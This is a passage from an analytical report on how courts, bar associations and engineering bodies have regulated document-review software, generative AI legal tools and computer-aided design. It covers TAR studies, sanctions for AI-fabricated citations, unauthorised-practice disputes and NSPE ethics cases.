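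Even that figure was an upper limit, because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents only in the parts of the collection where they expected to find some, and there may have been more elsewhere. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them.

The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because average precision was 79%, so most of the documents they saw were useful, and they never saw the relevant ones the searches had missed. Salton (1986) objected that the searchers could have found more by broadening their searches and accepting more irrelevant results. That is probably true, but the lawyers had no reason to do so while they thought they had nearly everything.

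Many lawyers still regarded reading every document as the safe method when the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group in which judges, lawyers and technical experts write guidance on litigation, questioned this in a 2007 commentary. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) quotes the group's statement that the near-perfect accuracy of human review appeared to be a "myth". The group also said that the profession had neither the time nor the people to read everything. It described the comparison between human review and software as open to debate.

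Later research supported the doubts about human readers. Herbert Roitblat and two colleagues had two professional teams review 5,000 documents from a set that Verizon had already reviewed for the Justice Department. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%. Two software-assisted reviews had about the same recall as the teams and somewhat better precision. However, Roitblat's group scored all four reviews against Verizon's original selection, which may have been poor.

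The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, offered a better standard. In 2009 its Legal Track gave competing teams seven mock requests and 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Law students or professional reviewers labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Teams could appeal labels they thought were wrong, and a senior lawyer made the final decision.

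Grossman and Cormack realised that the final labels could also be used to score the reviewers' first attempts. They compared the reviewers with two of the competitors, a company called H5 and a team from the University of Waterloo:

| Subject of the request | Recall: software-assisted | Recall: manual | Precision: software-assisted | Precision: manual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
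| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The average difference in precision was highly significant, but the difference in recall was not. Two requests account for almost all of the recall gap, and manual review had slightly higher recall on two others. The two teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average, so even equal recall would have meant far less reading.

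Manual precision was so low partly because relevant documents were rare. Only about 2,500 documents concerned prepaid deals. Wrongly marking just 1% of the collection as relevant would have added more than 8,000 irrelevant ones.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of these misses to be plain mistakes, such as overlooking an email about shredding, and only 4% to be open to reasonable disagreement.

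The findings warrant caution. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the 11 competing teams because they expected them to make the best case for software. Their article therefore shows that software-assisted review can beat manual review, as its title claims, but not that it usually does. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and both helped to coordinate the Legal Track. Only the competing teams could appeal, so the final labels may favour their view of relevance. Grossman and Cormack argue that the bias ran the other way, because the teams failed to appeal some of the reviewers' errors.

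The most important limit on these results is that someone at Waterloo read every document the team produced. They are therefore good evidence for letting software choose what lawyers read, but much weaker for letting it decide alone.

### What judges decided and what professional groups endorsed

Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first opinion approving TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) recalls holding that lawyers could use TAR in suitable large cases if they followed a reasonable process with quality control. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces the passage where the opinion cited the 2011 article for the aim of higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the case.

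Peck wrote two more TAR rulings. In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) he treated it as settled that courts would let a party use TAR if it wanted to. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR instead of keyword searches, and Peck refused to order it. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* sums up the three rulings as making TAR acceptable, then routine, then the responding party's choice.

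These rulings allowed lawyers to use a method, but they did not set a minimum recall or approve any product, and a magistrate judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Few people were behind the change. Peck wrote all three opinions, and Grossman and Cormack thanked him in their article for comments on a draft.

The Sedona Conference had even less formal power, since it cannot license or discipline lawyers. Its main contribution besides the 2007 commentary was the principle that the party holding the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them. This principle protects lawyers who refuse to use TAR as much as those who adopt it, and Peck relied on it in *Hyles*. Lawyers never needed a bar association's approval to use TAR, although bar associations have since written ethics opinions on generative AI.

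### Generative AI and the contract lawyers

Generative AI tools don't need labelled examples. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as responsive, and a language model applies the description to each document and gives a reason for its answer.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test of one such tool, Relativity's aiR, on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. The firm compared it with a managed review in which a team of 24, according to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, worked with Relativity's older learning software. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

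| | Managed review | aiR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents selected from the sample | 120 | 224 |
| Responsive documents among them | 47 | 64 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 64.4% (52.3 to 75.3) | 87.7% (77.9 to 94.2) |
| Precision | 39.2% | 28.6% |

The AI system, aiR, found 17 more responsive documents in the sample than the managed review did, but it also selected 87 more irrelevant ones. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, argue that the two methods were not doing the same task. In the managed review, junior contract lawyers had the final say over what the software selected. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have achieved much more than 64% recall. When Cormack and Grossman applied the contract lawyers' decisions to aiR's selection too, aiR's recall fell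 to 59.5%. Without those decisions, aiR's recall was 88% and the older software's was 97%, although reaching 97% would have required a great deal of reading.

This objection seems right, but it does not justify the old method. If the client wants the expert's view of which documents are responsive, the contract lawyers were discarding a third of them. The test is therefore stronger evidence against letting contract lawyers make the final decision than for choosing generative AI over older software.

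Cormack and Grossman also report that their own method, trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels, did about as well as aiR and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer once the documents had been prepared. They invented the method, so they have an interest in that result. The test used only one case, which was famous, so aiR might do worse on a dispute that the press has never written about.

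Contract lawyers have the most work to lose. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a roughly 98% cut in attorney review time in the Redgrave test, though this is a vendor's figure from a single case. The senior lawyers who run a case still set the strategy, argue in court and sign the certificate. They had less reason to resist than the anesthesiologists who faced Sedasys, because the software took over work they had already delegated to cheaper staff. Firms that billed clients for that staff's time still lose income.

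The party producing the documents normally pays for the review, so it gets most of the saving. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) covers 47 people in the industry and compares 23 answers that priced both generative AI review and on-site attorney review per document. The AI price was clearly lower in 18 of them and clearly higher in none. The survey is small, and Robinson is chief marketing officer of a company that sells both services. The prices also leave out some costs, such as human checks. When Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity what aiR would cost beyond the allowance in a subscription, the company would not tell them.

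This way of paying creates a conflict of interest that the medical cases lack. The company chooses the software and may gain a lot if it misses a damaging email, whereas a hospital gains nothing when its software misses a tumour.

### Who sees the error rate

Judge Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, ruled on generative AI review in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* on 30 June 2026. LinkedIn had used 25 keyword searches to narrow its files, leaving 204,444 documents for aiR to review. The tool would classify each one as responsive or not, and people would check samples from each category. Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for this use. The plaintiffs never challenged this use of the tool, so Beeler did not have to decide whether it was accurate enough.

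The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of people checking the results, but Beeler denied the request. An earlier agreement between the parties required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR, and she treated aiR as a form of TAR. Courts also dislike demands to investigate how an opponent searched, and allow them only when the party making them can point to a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents.

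Beeler also refused to make LinkedIn drop the keyword searches, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the searches were too narrow. Using two filters in a row can miss more relevant documents than using either alone. If keywords catch 80% of the relevant documents and the AI catches 90% of those, overall recall is 72%. A sample of the documents the AI rejected would reveal only the relevant ones that the AI missed, not those that the keywords missed.

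The parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a case in the same court, agreed to much more openness in July 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that they must disclose every prompt, sample the rejected documents with a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, and aim for an elusion rate of no more than 3%. That margin requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. In the earlier example of a million documents, a 3% elusion rate would mean 26,400 missed documents and a recall of 77%, so the target is fairly loose. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that lawyers should negotiate error rates at the start of a case, because a judge may not order them later.

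British judges have been a little more cautious. In December 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, in *Gormsen v. Meta*, neither required nor prohibited AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal accepted the technology as a supplement to human review, subject to rigorous checks, but doubted whether language models could handle such a complex case.

If a tool fails, the opposing party can ask the judge to order a new search or penalise the lawyer who signed the certificate. But that party must first find the failure, which is difficult when the other side holds both the missing documents and the test results. Prosecutors are in a stronger position than most private plaintiffs, because a company under investigation has good reason to cooperate. In *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*, Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) report that prosecutors often demand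 details of a company's review protocol and ask probing questions about its AI methods.

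## Bar associations, generative AI and legal software for the public

Lawyers began using document review software without asking a bar association, and many did the same with chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bar associations have since told lawyers that they may use generative AI if they check its work, protect clients' secrets and charge fairly. They have been much stricter about software that helps the public without a lawyer, and bar committees have often tried to stop it as unauthorised practice of law.

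### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers filed a response that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done the research but could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked it for style but did not read any of the decisions.

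Judge Castel's sanctions ruling, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), describes several missed chances to catch the mistake. Schwartz searched for one of the decisions, "Varghese", without success, but thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases either. When the judge ordered copies, LoDuca submitted excerpts from decisions that did not exist. The "Varghese" excerpt began as a wrongful death claim and turned into a man's complaint that an airline had refused to let him board. Schwartz and LoDuca did not start to admit what had happened until late May.

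Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not making sure their filings were accurate. Bar associations later took much the same position.

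### From state guidance to Formal Opinion 512

Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists guidance from bodies in 16 states and the District of Columbia, and the list is incomplete. The State Bar of California published its guide in late 2023. Florida and New Jersey followed in January 2024, and Kentucky, the District of Columbia and West Virginia had also issued guidance by June.

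The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. LawNext, a legal technology news site, found "no earth-shattering insights" in it, because it mostly covered the same duties as the state opinions. The ABA's opinions are also only persuasive, as Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* points out, so state bars and courts can take a different approach. Several have done so:

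| Duty | Opinion 512 | A state's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Understand what the particular tool can and cannot do, and check its output as much as the task requires | Texas: always verify the tool's responses |
| Confidentiality | Assess the risk of disclosure, and in some cases get the client's informed consent, especially if the tool learns from what users type | Florida: get consent before giving confidential information to an outside AI program |
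| Disclosure | Whether to tell the client depends on the facts | West Virginia: consult the client first and get written consent |
| Supervision | Managers must set policies, train staff and monitor compliance | Oregon: supervise the tool much like an assistant who is not a lawyer |
| Fees | Charge for time actually spent, and perhaps less for fixed-fee work | Virginia: no duty to cut a flat fee just because AI made the work faster |

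The fee rules can cost lawyers a lot of money. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend five hours drafting a motion, and now spends 15 minutes instructing an AI tool and an hour checking the draft. The bill falls from $2,000 to $500 under Opinion 512. The New York State Bar Association has also told lawyers not to bill for time AI saves them or time they spend learning to use it, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Under Opinion 512, charging the same flat fee with AI as without it may also be unreasonable. A lawyer who charges a flat $2,000 is better off in Virginia, where the fee only has to remain reasonable.

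Opinion 512 also suggests that lawyers may one day have to use generative AI to do certain tasks competently. The New York State Bar Association's 2024 report made a similar point, and a summary in the National Law Review took it to mean that refusing to use AI might breach a lawyer's duties. Neither body set a test for when lawyers would have to use it. The history of technology-assisted review suggests that such a requirement could take a long time to develop, since Peck still refused to order that technology's use in *Hyles*, four years after first approving it.

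Newer guidance covers AI agents. In February 2026 the Oregon State Bar approved, with conditions, the use of agents to deal with prospective clients, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026). California updated its guide in May to say that lawyers cannot delegate legal judgment to an agent. Alabama's opinion covers agents but creates no new duties, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

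The Florida Bar may go furthest. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports that under its draft opinion, agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything else that requires a lawyer's own judgment. A committee was due to vote on the draft in the second week of December, with a final vote likely in the spring. The word "never" is hard to defend because even better evidence would not allow a Florida lawyer to let an agent negotiate a small claim. The American Medical Association, by contrast, says that agents must earn clinical authority through evidence.

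Opinion 512 and the state opinions that followed it regulate lawyers rather than software. They set no maximum error rate and approve no product. This is reasonable because ethics committees aren't equipped to test software, and a duty to check the output still applies after a vendor updates its tool, when an old test result might not. But the approach depends on lawyers actually checking the output and on those checks catching the errors that matter.

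### How often legal research tools are wrong

Opinion 512 comes closest to assessing software where it says that a tool designed for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. Researchers at Stanford and Yale had already posted results that cast doubt on this advice. For *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), they put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. These tools search a legal database and then have a language model write an answer from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The vendors had advertised this method as a way to stop language models from inventing law.

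Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Westlaw's tool once described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The legal tools did better than GPT-4, the general chatbot in the study, so the ABA was right that they are safer. But a lawyer who checked their answers less would still have missed many errors.

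The products have changed since those tests in 2024, and some questions contained deliberate mistakes, so the figures may overstate how often a lawyer sees an error today. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer features that compare the laws of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and scored the answers against a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor:

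| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA (a research tool) | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Afane and colleagues included developers of STARA. When they investigated its apparent errors, they found that the government's lawyers had overlooked many laws, and correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so some of those tools' apparent errors may also have been correct answers. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. These problems make the comparison somewhat unfair to the vendors, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

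Lexis+ AI's recall of 29% is the most worrying figure for the bar associations' approach. The tool missed about seven in ten of the laws in the government's survey. A lawyer who looked up every law it cited would confirm that most were real and relevant, but would not discover the laws it had missed. Good precision misled the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study in the same way.

Checking works much better against invented cases than against omissions, because anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two. For invented cases, it probably also works better than an accuracy threshold would. If a tool invents one citation in 100, a brief with 20 citations has an 18% chance of containing at least one fake, assuming the errors are independent. Getting that chance below 1% would require a tool that invents no more than about one citation in 2,000. A threshold would be more useful for omissions,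 which take a single lawyer a lot of work to find but are fairly easy for a testing body to measure.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) shows what such a test might look like. AI models read a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, then had to choose the right description from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, none of the descriptions was right. Six generative models still picked one in 38% to 86% of those items. These were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so the best models of late 2026 might do much better. Accepting the best model's answer only when a second kind of model agreed halved its wrong citations. A bar association could ask vendors to report results from this method without having to invent its own.

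### Sanctions for false citations

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions about filings with content that AI made up, including filings by people without lawyers. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). By October 2026 it had 2,203, and Demir counts 1,264 from 2026 alone. In 933 of the cases, someone cited a real authority for something it did not support, which takes longer to catch than a fake name.

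These numbers show that telling lawyers to check AI output has not been enough. They do not show that ethics opinions have failed, because far more people use AI than in 2023, judges look harder for fakes, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. Better models may not have solved the problem either. According to Demir, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent decline in false citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

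Some of the cases also involve specialist legal tools. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*. In October another federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal points from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

Some penalties are now far heavier than the one in *Mata*. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). A Florida lawyer was fined and referred for discipline after an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in his filings (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). Admitting fault still helps lawyers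 who face sanctions. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but did not fine the one who took responsibility despite having received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

Judges imposed all these penalties, though a state bar can start disciplinary proceedings after a referral. Courts and bars are responding by making the duty to check more explicit. New York's courts adopted a rule in June 2026 that permits AI and requires careful review but not disclosure, according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026). California and Texas have proposed rules on verifying citations. The Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026) considers whether lawyers must also look for AI errors in their opponents'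 filings and when they must report them.

### Unauthorised practice and LegalZoom

Every American state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. There is no nationally agreed definition of unauthorised practice, according to the National Law Review's summary of the New York report. In general, anyone may publish a book of blank forms or explain the law to the public, but only a lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Software that asks questions and fills in a form falls between the two.

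A Texas court banned one such program, Quicken Family Lawyer, in 1999. The state legislature soon passed an exemption for software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then threw out the ban.

LegalZoom had a longer dispute with the North Carolina State Bar. Its software completes wills, company registrations and other documents using customers' answers to online questions. The Bar looked into the company in 2003 and dropped the matter, but in 2008 it told LegalZoom to stop. LegalZoom sued in 2011, after the Bar had also refused to register its prepaid legal plans.

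LegalZoom and the Bar disagreed about what the software did. North Carolinians may write their own legal documents, and LegalZoom said its software merely recorded customers' answers, as a typist would. The Bar said the software decided which clauses to include, and that this was a lawyer's work. In 2014 a state judge declined to rule for either side without more evidence of how the program worked.

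### The Dental Board ruling

A case about teeth whitening then strengthened LegalZoom's position. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When cheaper whitening services opened in shopping malls and salons, dentists complained to the board, mostly about prices rather than harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of breaking competition law.

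The board claimed the immunity from antitrust law that states have when they regulate, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim six to three in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). A board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates is immune only if it carries out a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself.

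The ruling meant that a board run by practitioners might have to defend its decisions under ordinary competition law, where private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, but it did not make every restriction illegal. Practising lawyers run most state bars, so a bar that orders a software company to stop is in a similar position unless a court or independent official properly reviews the order.

LegalZoom sued the State Bar again in June 2015, this time under federal antitrust law, and asked for $10.5 million. They settled in October. In 2016 North Carolina passed a law allowing such websites on several conditions:

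- A lawyer licensed in the state must review every blank template.
- The company must tell customers that the forms do not replace a lawyer's advice.
- Customers must be able to see the blank template or the finished document before they complete the purchase.
- The company may not disclaim liability or force customers to bring disputes outside the state.

This seems better than either a ban or no rules, because it gives customers someone to sue and directs a lawyer's review to where it is most useful. But it suits software with fixed templates. A chatbot that writes each document from scratch probably doesn't qualify, because it has no template for a lawyer to review.

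Under the Dental Board ruling, a state's highest court is still generally immune from antitrust liability when it makes the decision itself. In 2021 the Florida Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that TIKD, an app for fighting traffic tickets, was practising law without a licence. Drivers uploaded a photo of the ticket and paid a flat fee, and a licensed Florida lawyer handled the case. The Florida Bar had asked for the ruling, but because the court made it, the antitrust risk was much smaller.

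### Utah's trial

Utah tried collecting evidence instead. In August 2020 its Supreme Court started a pilot programme, often called a regulatory sandbox, in which companies could apply for exemptions from the rules on who may practise law and who may own a law firm. The court planned to run the pilot for two years and later extended it to seven. A past president of the Utah State Bar had co-chaired the group that proposed it.

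A new office assessed the risk that each applicant's customers would get a wrong or unsuitable legal result, fail to use a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, or buy a service they did not need. It treated software that worked without a lawyer as high risk. Companies had to report regularly on their services and complaints, and the office could take away their permission.

The office's reports showed roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services. That is encouraging, but complaints are a poor measure of bad advice because people often don't know that they had a better option. If one customer in 3,000 complains, but only one in 100 of those who get bad advice do, then 100 customers in every 3,000, or about 3%, got bad advice. Nobody has reliable figures for how many victims complain or how often lawyers give bad advice on the same problems.

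The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that these services did not cause widespread, obvious harm. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because lawyers were involved in many of the services. Independent lawyers could provide much better evidence, at modest cost, by reviewing a random sample of the advice.

### AI legal advice for the public

The FTC has asked for evidence of how well legal software performs, which bar associations do not ask for in their opinions. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC's final order in 2025 barred it from claiming, without evidence, that its service performs like a human lawyer. A company with that evidence would satisfy the FTC but could still be charged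 with unauthorised practice of law.

The same question now arises with general chatbots, on a much larger scale. In March 2026 an American subsidiary of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had settled. The subsidiary was her opponent in that dispute and had to pay lawyers to answer her filings. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025 would let users sue a chatbot's operator over advice that only a licensed professional may give.

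The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include a guideline on unauthorised practice and public-facing AI. The association said the guidelines should help to avoid unauthorised practice and keep legal decisions "in human hands" (reported in Katz, 2026, *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*). The guidelines are for lawyers, so they will have little direct effect on what a chatbot company offers the public.

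People who use chatbots without a lawyer face a real risk. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems in everyday terms and may start from a popular misconception, which a model then accepts and builds on. This is plausible, and Magesh and colleagues found a tool that failed to correct a false premise, but the argument does not establish how often ordinary users are harmed.

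### What bar associations earn from products

Bar associations also have business relationships with software companies. Many state bars have long given members free access to Fastcase, a legal research service, and paid the vendor out of dues. Such deals also give the vendor a large group of users to whom it can sell more advanced products, and Fastcase's owner later began selling an AI research assistant.

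In other deals, a vendor gives members a discount and pays the association a royalty or sponsors its events. American tax law encourages royalties, because a nonprofit generally pays no tax on income from licensing its name but may owe tax if it provides services in return. An association that only licenses its name could therefore keep more of the money than one that charged the vendor for testing the product.

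Bar associations rarely publish the terms of their deals for AI products, so it is unclear how many earn royalties from them, or how much. A share of sales would give an association the same incentive that the American Medical Association had under its Sunbeam deal. Opinion 512's advice that legal tools may need less checking favours the products that bars tend to offer members, though there is no evidence that royalties influenced it. Suspicion of such influence would be easier to dismiss if associations published their contracts.

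### Client protection or income protection?

Client protection explains the opinions on tools lawyers use fairly well. Lawyers gain speed, but the rules on fees pass much of the saving to clients who pay by the hour, and the rules on confidentiality make some convenient tools harder to use. If the profession cared only about income, bars everywhere would probably have followed Virginia on flat fees. The weakness of these opinions is their lack of evidence about the tools. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) goes further, calling some of the guidance incomplete or incorrect.

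The restrictions on software for the public are harder to explain that way. When the Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode surveyed enforcement in 1981, only about 2% of the matters bars reported came from customers and involved a specific injury. That figure is old, and victims of bad advice may not complain, but it suggests that bars were mostly not responding to injured customers. TIKD's customers even had licensed lawyers representing them. In 2022 the ABA's delegates reaffirmed their opposition to letting nonlawyers own law firms, despite the trial in Utah.

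There is evidence on the other side too. Some clients have lost their right to stay in the country because of people posing as immigration lawyers, and missing a court deadline can do equally permanent harm. In January 2026 the New York State Bar Association adopted recommendations to help civil legal aid organisations use AI. Melnitsky (2026) says in *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* that this could expand access to justice. Most legal aid clients can't afford a private lawyer, though, so this support costs the association's members little.

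The bar fails the test of self-interest suggested earlier. It requires no evidence of accuracy for software that makes lawyers faster, but such evidence would not by itself make it legal for software to replace them. The best defence of this difference is that a lawyer can check the output and answer for it, whereas a tenant facing eviction can't. This is a good argument when the tenant could otherwise hire a lawyer. But the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot is usually to face the problem alone.

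## Engineering bodies: responsible charge, standards and certification

Engineering societies, much like bar associations, advise their members to check AI output and answer for the result. Engineers have worked under a version of this rule since they began using computers for their calculations, so it has a longer record in engineering than in law. Engineering also has bodies that write technical standards for products, and some of these standards specify the evidence required for a computer model or an AI system.

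### Responsible charge and the seal

American states license engineers whose work affects the public, such as those who design bridges, buildings and water systems. A licensed engineer signs the final drawings and stamps them with a personal seal, which identifies who is responsible if the design is unsafe. Building departments often refuse plans without a seal.

Engineers may seal only work for which they were in responsible charge. The state licensing boards' model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), adds that the engineer must be involved from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings is not enough.

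NSPE is a voluntary society whose ethics opinions are only guidance, but state boards can enforce the rule. In North Carolina, the engineer must have the authority to change or reject work throughout its development, according to the training course *Ethics Program 2026* (2026). The state's board can restrict the practice of engineers it disciplines, or require more education or a new examination.

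Most American engineers have no licence, because states generally exempt those who design products for manufacturers. The software in a car therefore does not need an engineer's seal, although a bridge does.

### The Hartford roof

The best-known failure of a computer-aided design happened under this system. Early on 18 January 1978, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow. About 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there the evening before, but the building was empty when the roof fell and nobody was hurt.

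The roof was a grid of steel bars covering more than two acres. Its engineers analysed it by computer in the early 1970s, when this was still unusual, and expected the method to save a lot of steel. They assumed that braces held each 30-foot bar in the top layer at its midpoint. The city's investigators found that the bars along the edges could still bow sideways because the braces there worked in only one direction.

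This mistake matters a great deal for a slender bar under compression, because the load at which it buckles falls with the square of its unsupported length:

Unsupported length: 15 feet → 30 feet (2 times)
Buckling load: 1 / 2² = one quarter

Other investigators blamed twisting of the bars or a faulty weld. The parties settled out of court, so no judge ruled on the cause. According to the main account, though, the program's arithmetic was correct, but the roof it analyzed differed from the one the builders put up.

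One warning came during construction, when the roof sagged about twice as far as the computer analysis had predicted. When told, the engineers replied that some difference between calculation and reality was to be expected.

Licensed engineers directed the work at Hartford, so responsible charge was in place. The case shows that a person can be in charge and still trust the computer over a measurement. The rule made it clear who could be sued, but it did not lead anyone to repeat the calculation by hand.

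### How NSPE accepted design software

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review first ruled on computerised design in 1990, in *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6). It decided that engineers could seal drawings made with computer-aided drafting and design software, whether they had used the software themselves or directed others who did. The Board worried that engineers would use the software as a "crutch" and adopt solutions they did not understand, but it did not ask how accurate the software was.

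The Board also used the case to relax an earlier opinion. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed his staff's plans without reviewing them in detail, because there were too many plans to do so. The Board called this unethical, and engineers objected that it was normal practice. In 1990 the Board said that an engineer could seal other people's plans after checking them "in some detail", because the code of ethics had to reflect how engineers generally work.

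There is a good argument for letting common practice shape the standard, since engineers will ignore a rule that no large firm can follow. But common practice can also lower the standard. If most engineers come to skim what AI produces, a future Board could cite Case 90-6 as a reason to accept skimming.

NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998) concerns a chemical engineer who bought a CD-ROM of standard designs and began offering construction services. The advertisement for the CD-ROM read, "never designed a highway before? No problem." The Board found the engineer's conduct unethical because a disc could not make the engineer competent. It added that it was not rejecting computers as such.

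In these opinions, the Board objected only to unsupervised or incompetent use of software. This is understandable, because computers mostly replaced the work of drafters and of junior staff who did calculations, while licensed engineers kept the design decisions and the seal and could take on more projects. The CD-ROM was different because it might have let outsiders do specialists' work. The Board would have objected however good the CD-ROM's designs were, much as the American College of Radiology's proposed rule would keep accurate software from people who can't read scans. The safety argument is also similar, since someone who has never designed a highway is unlikely to notice what a standard design leaves out.

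### Case 24-02

The Board considered generative AI in NSPE's Case 24-02, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. NSPE had released the opinion by about September 2025, when *FL PE Matters* (2025), a newsletter for Florida engineers, listed it among five new cases.

In the case, a client hires an experienced environmental engineer to write a report on a chemical contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data. The engineer must also prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The engineer is a weak writer and used to rely on a mentor, now retired, to review drafts.

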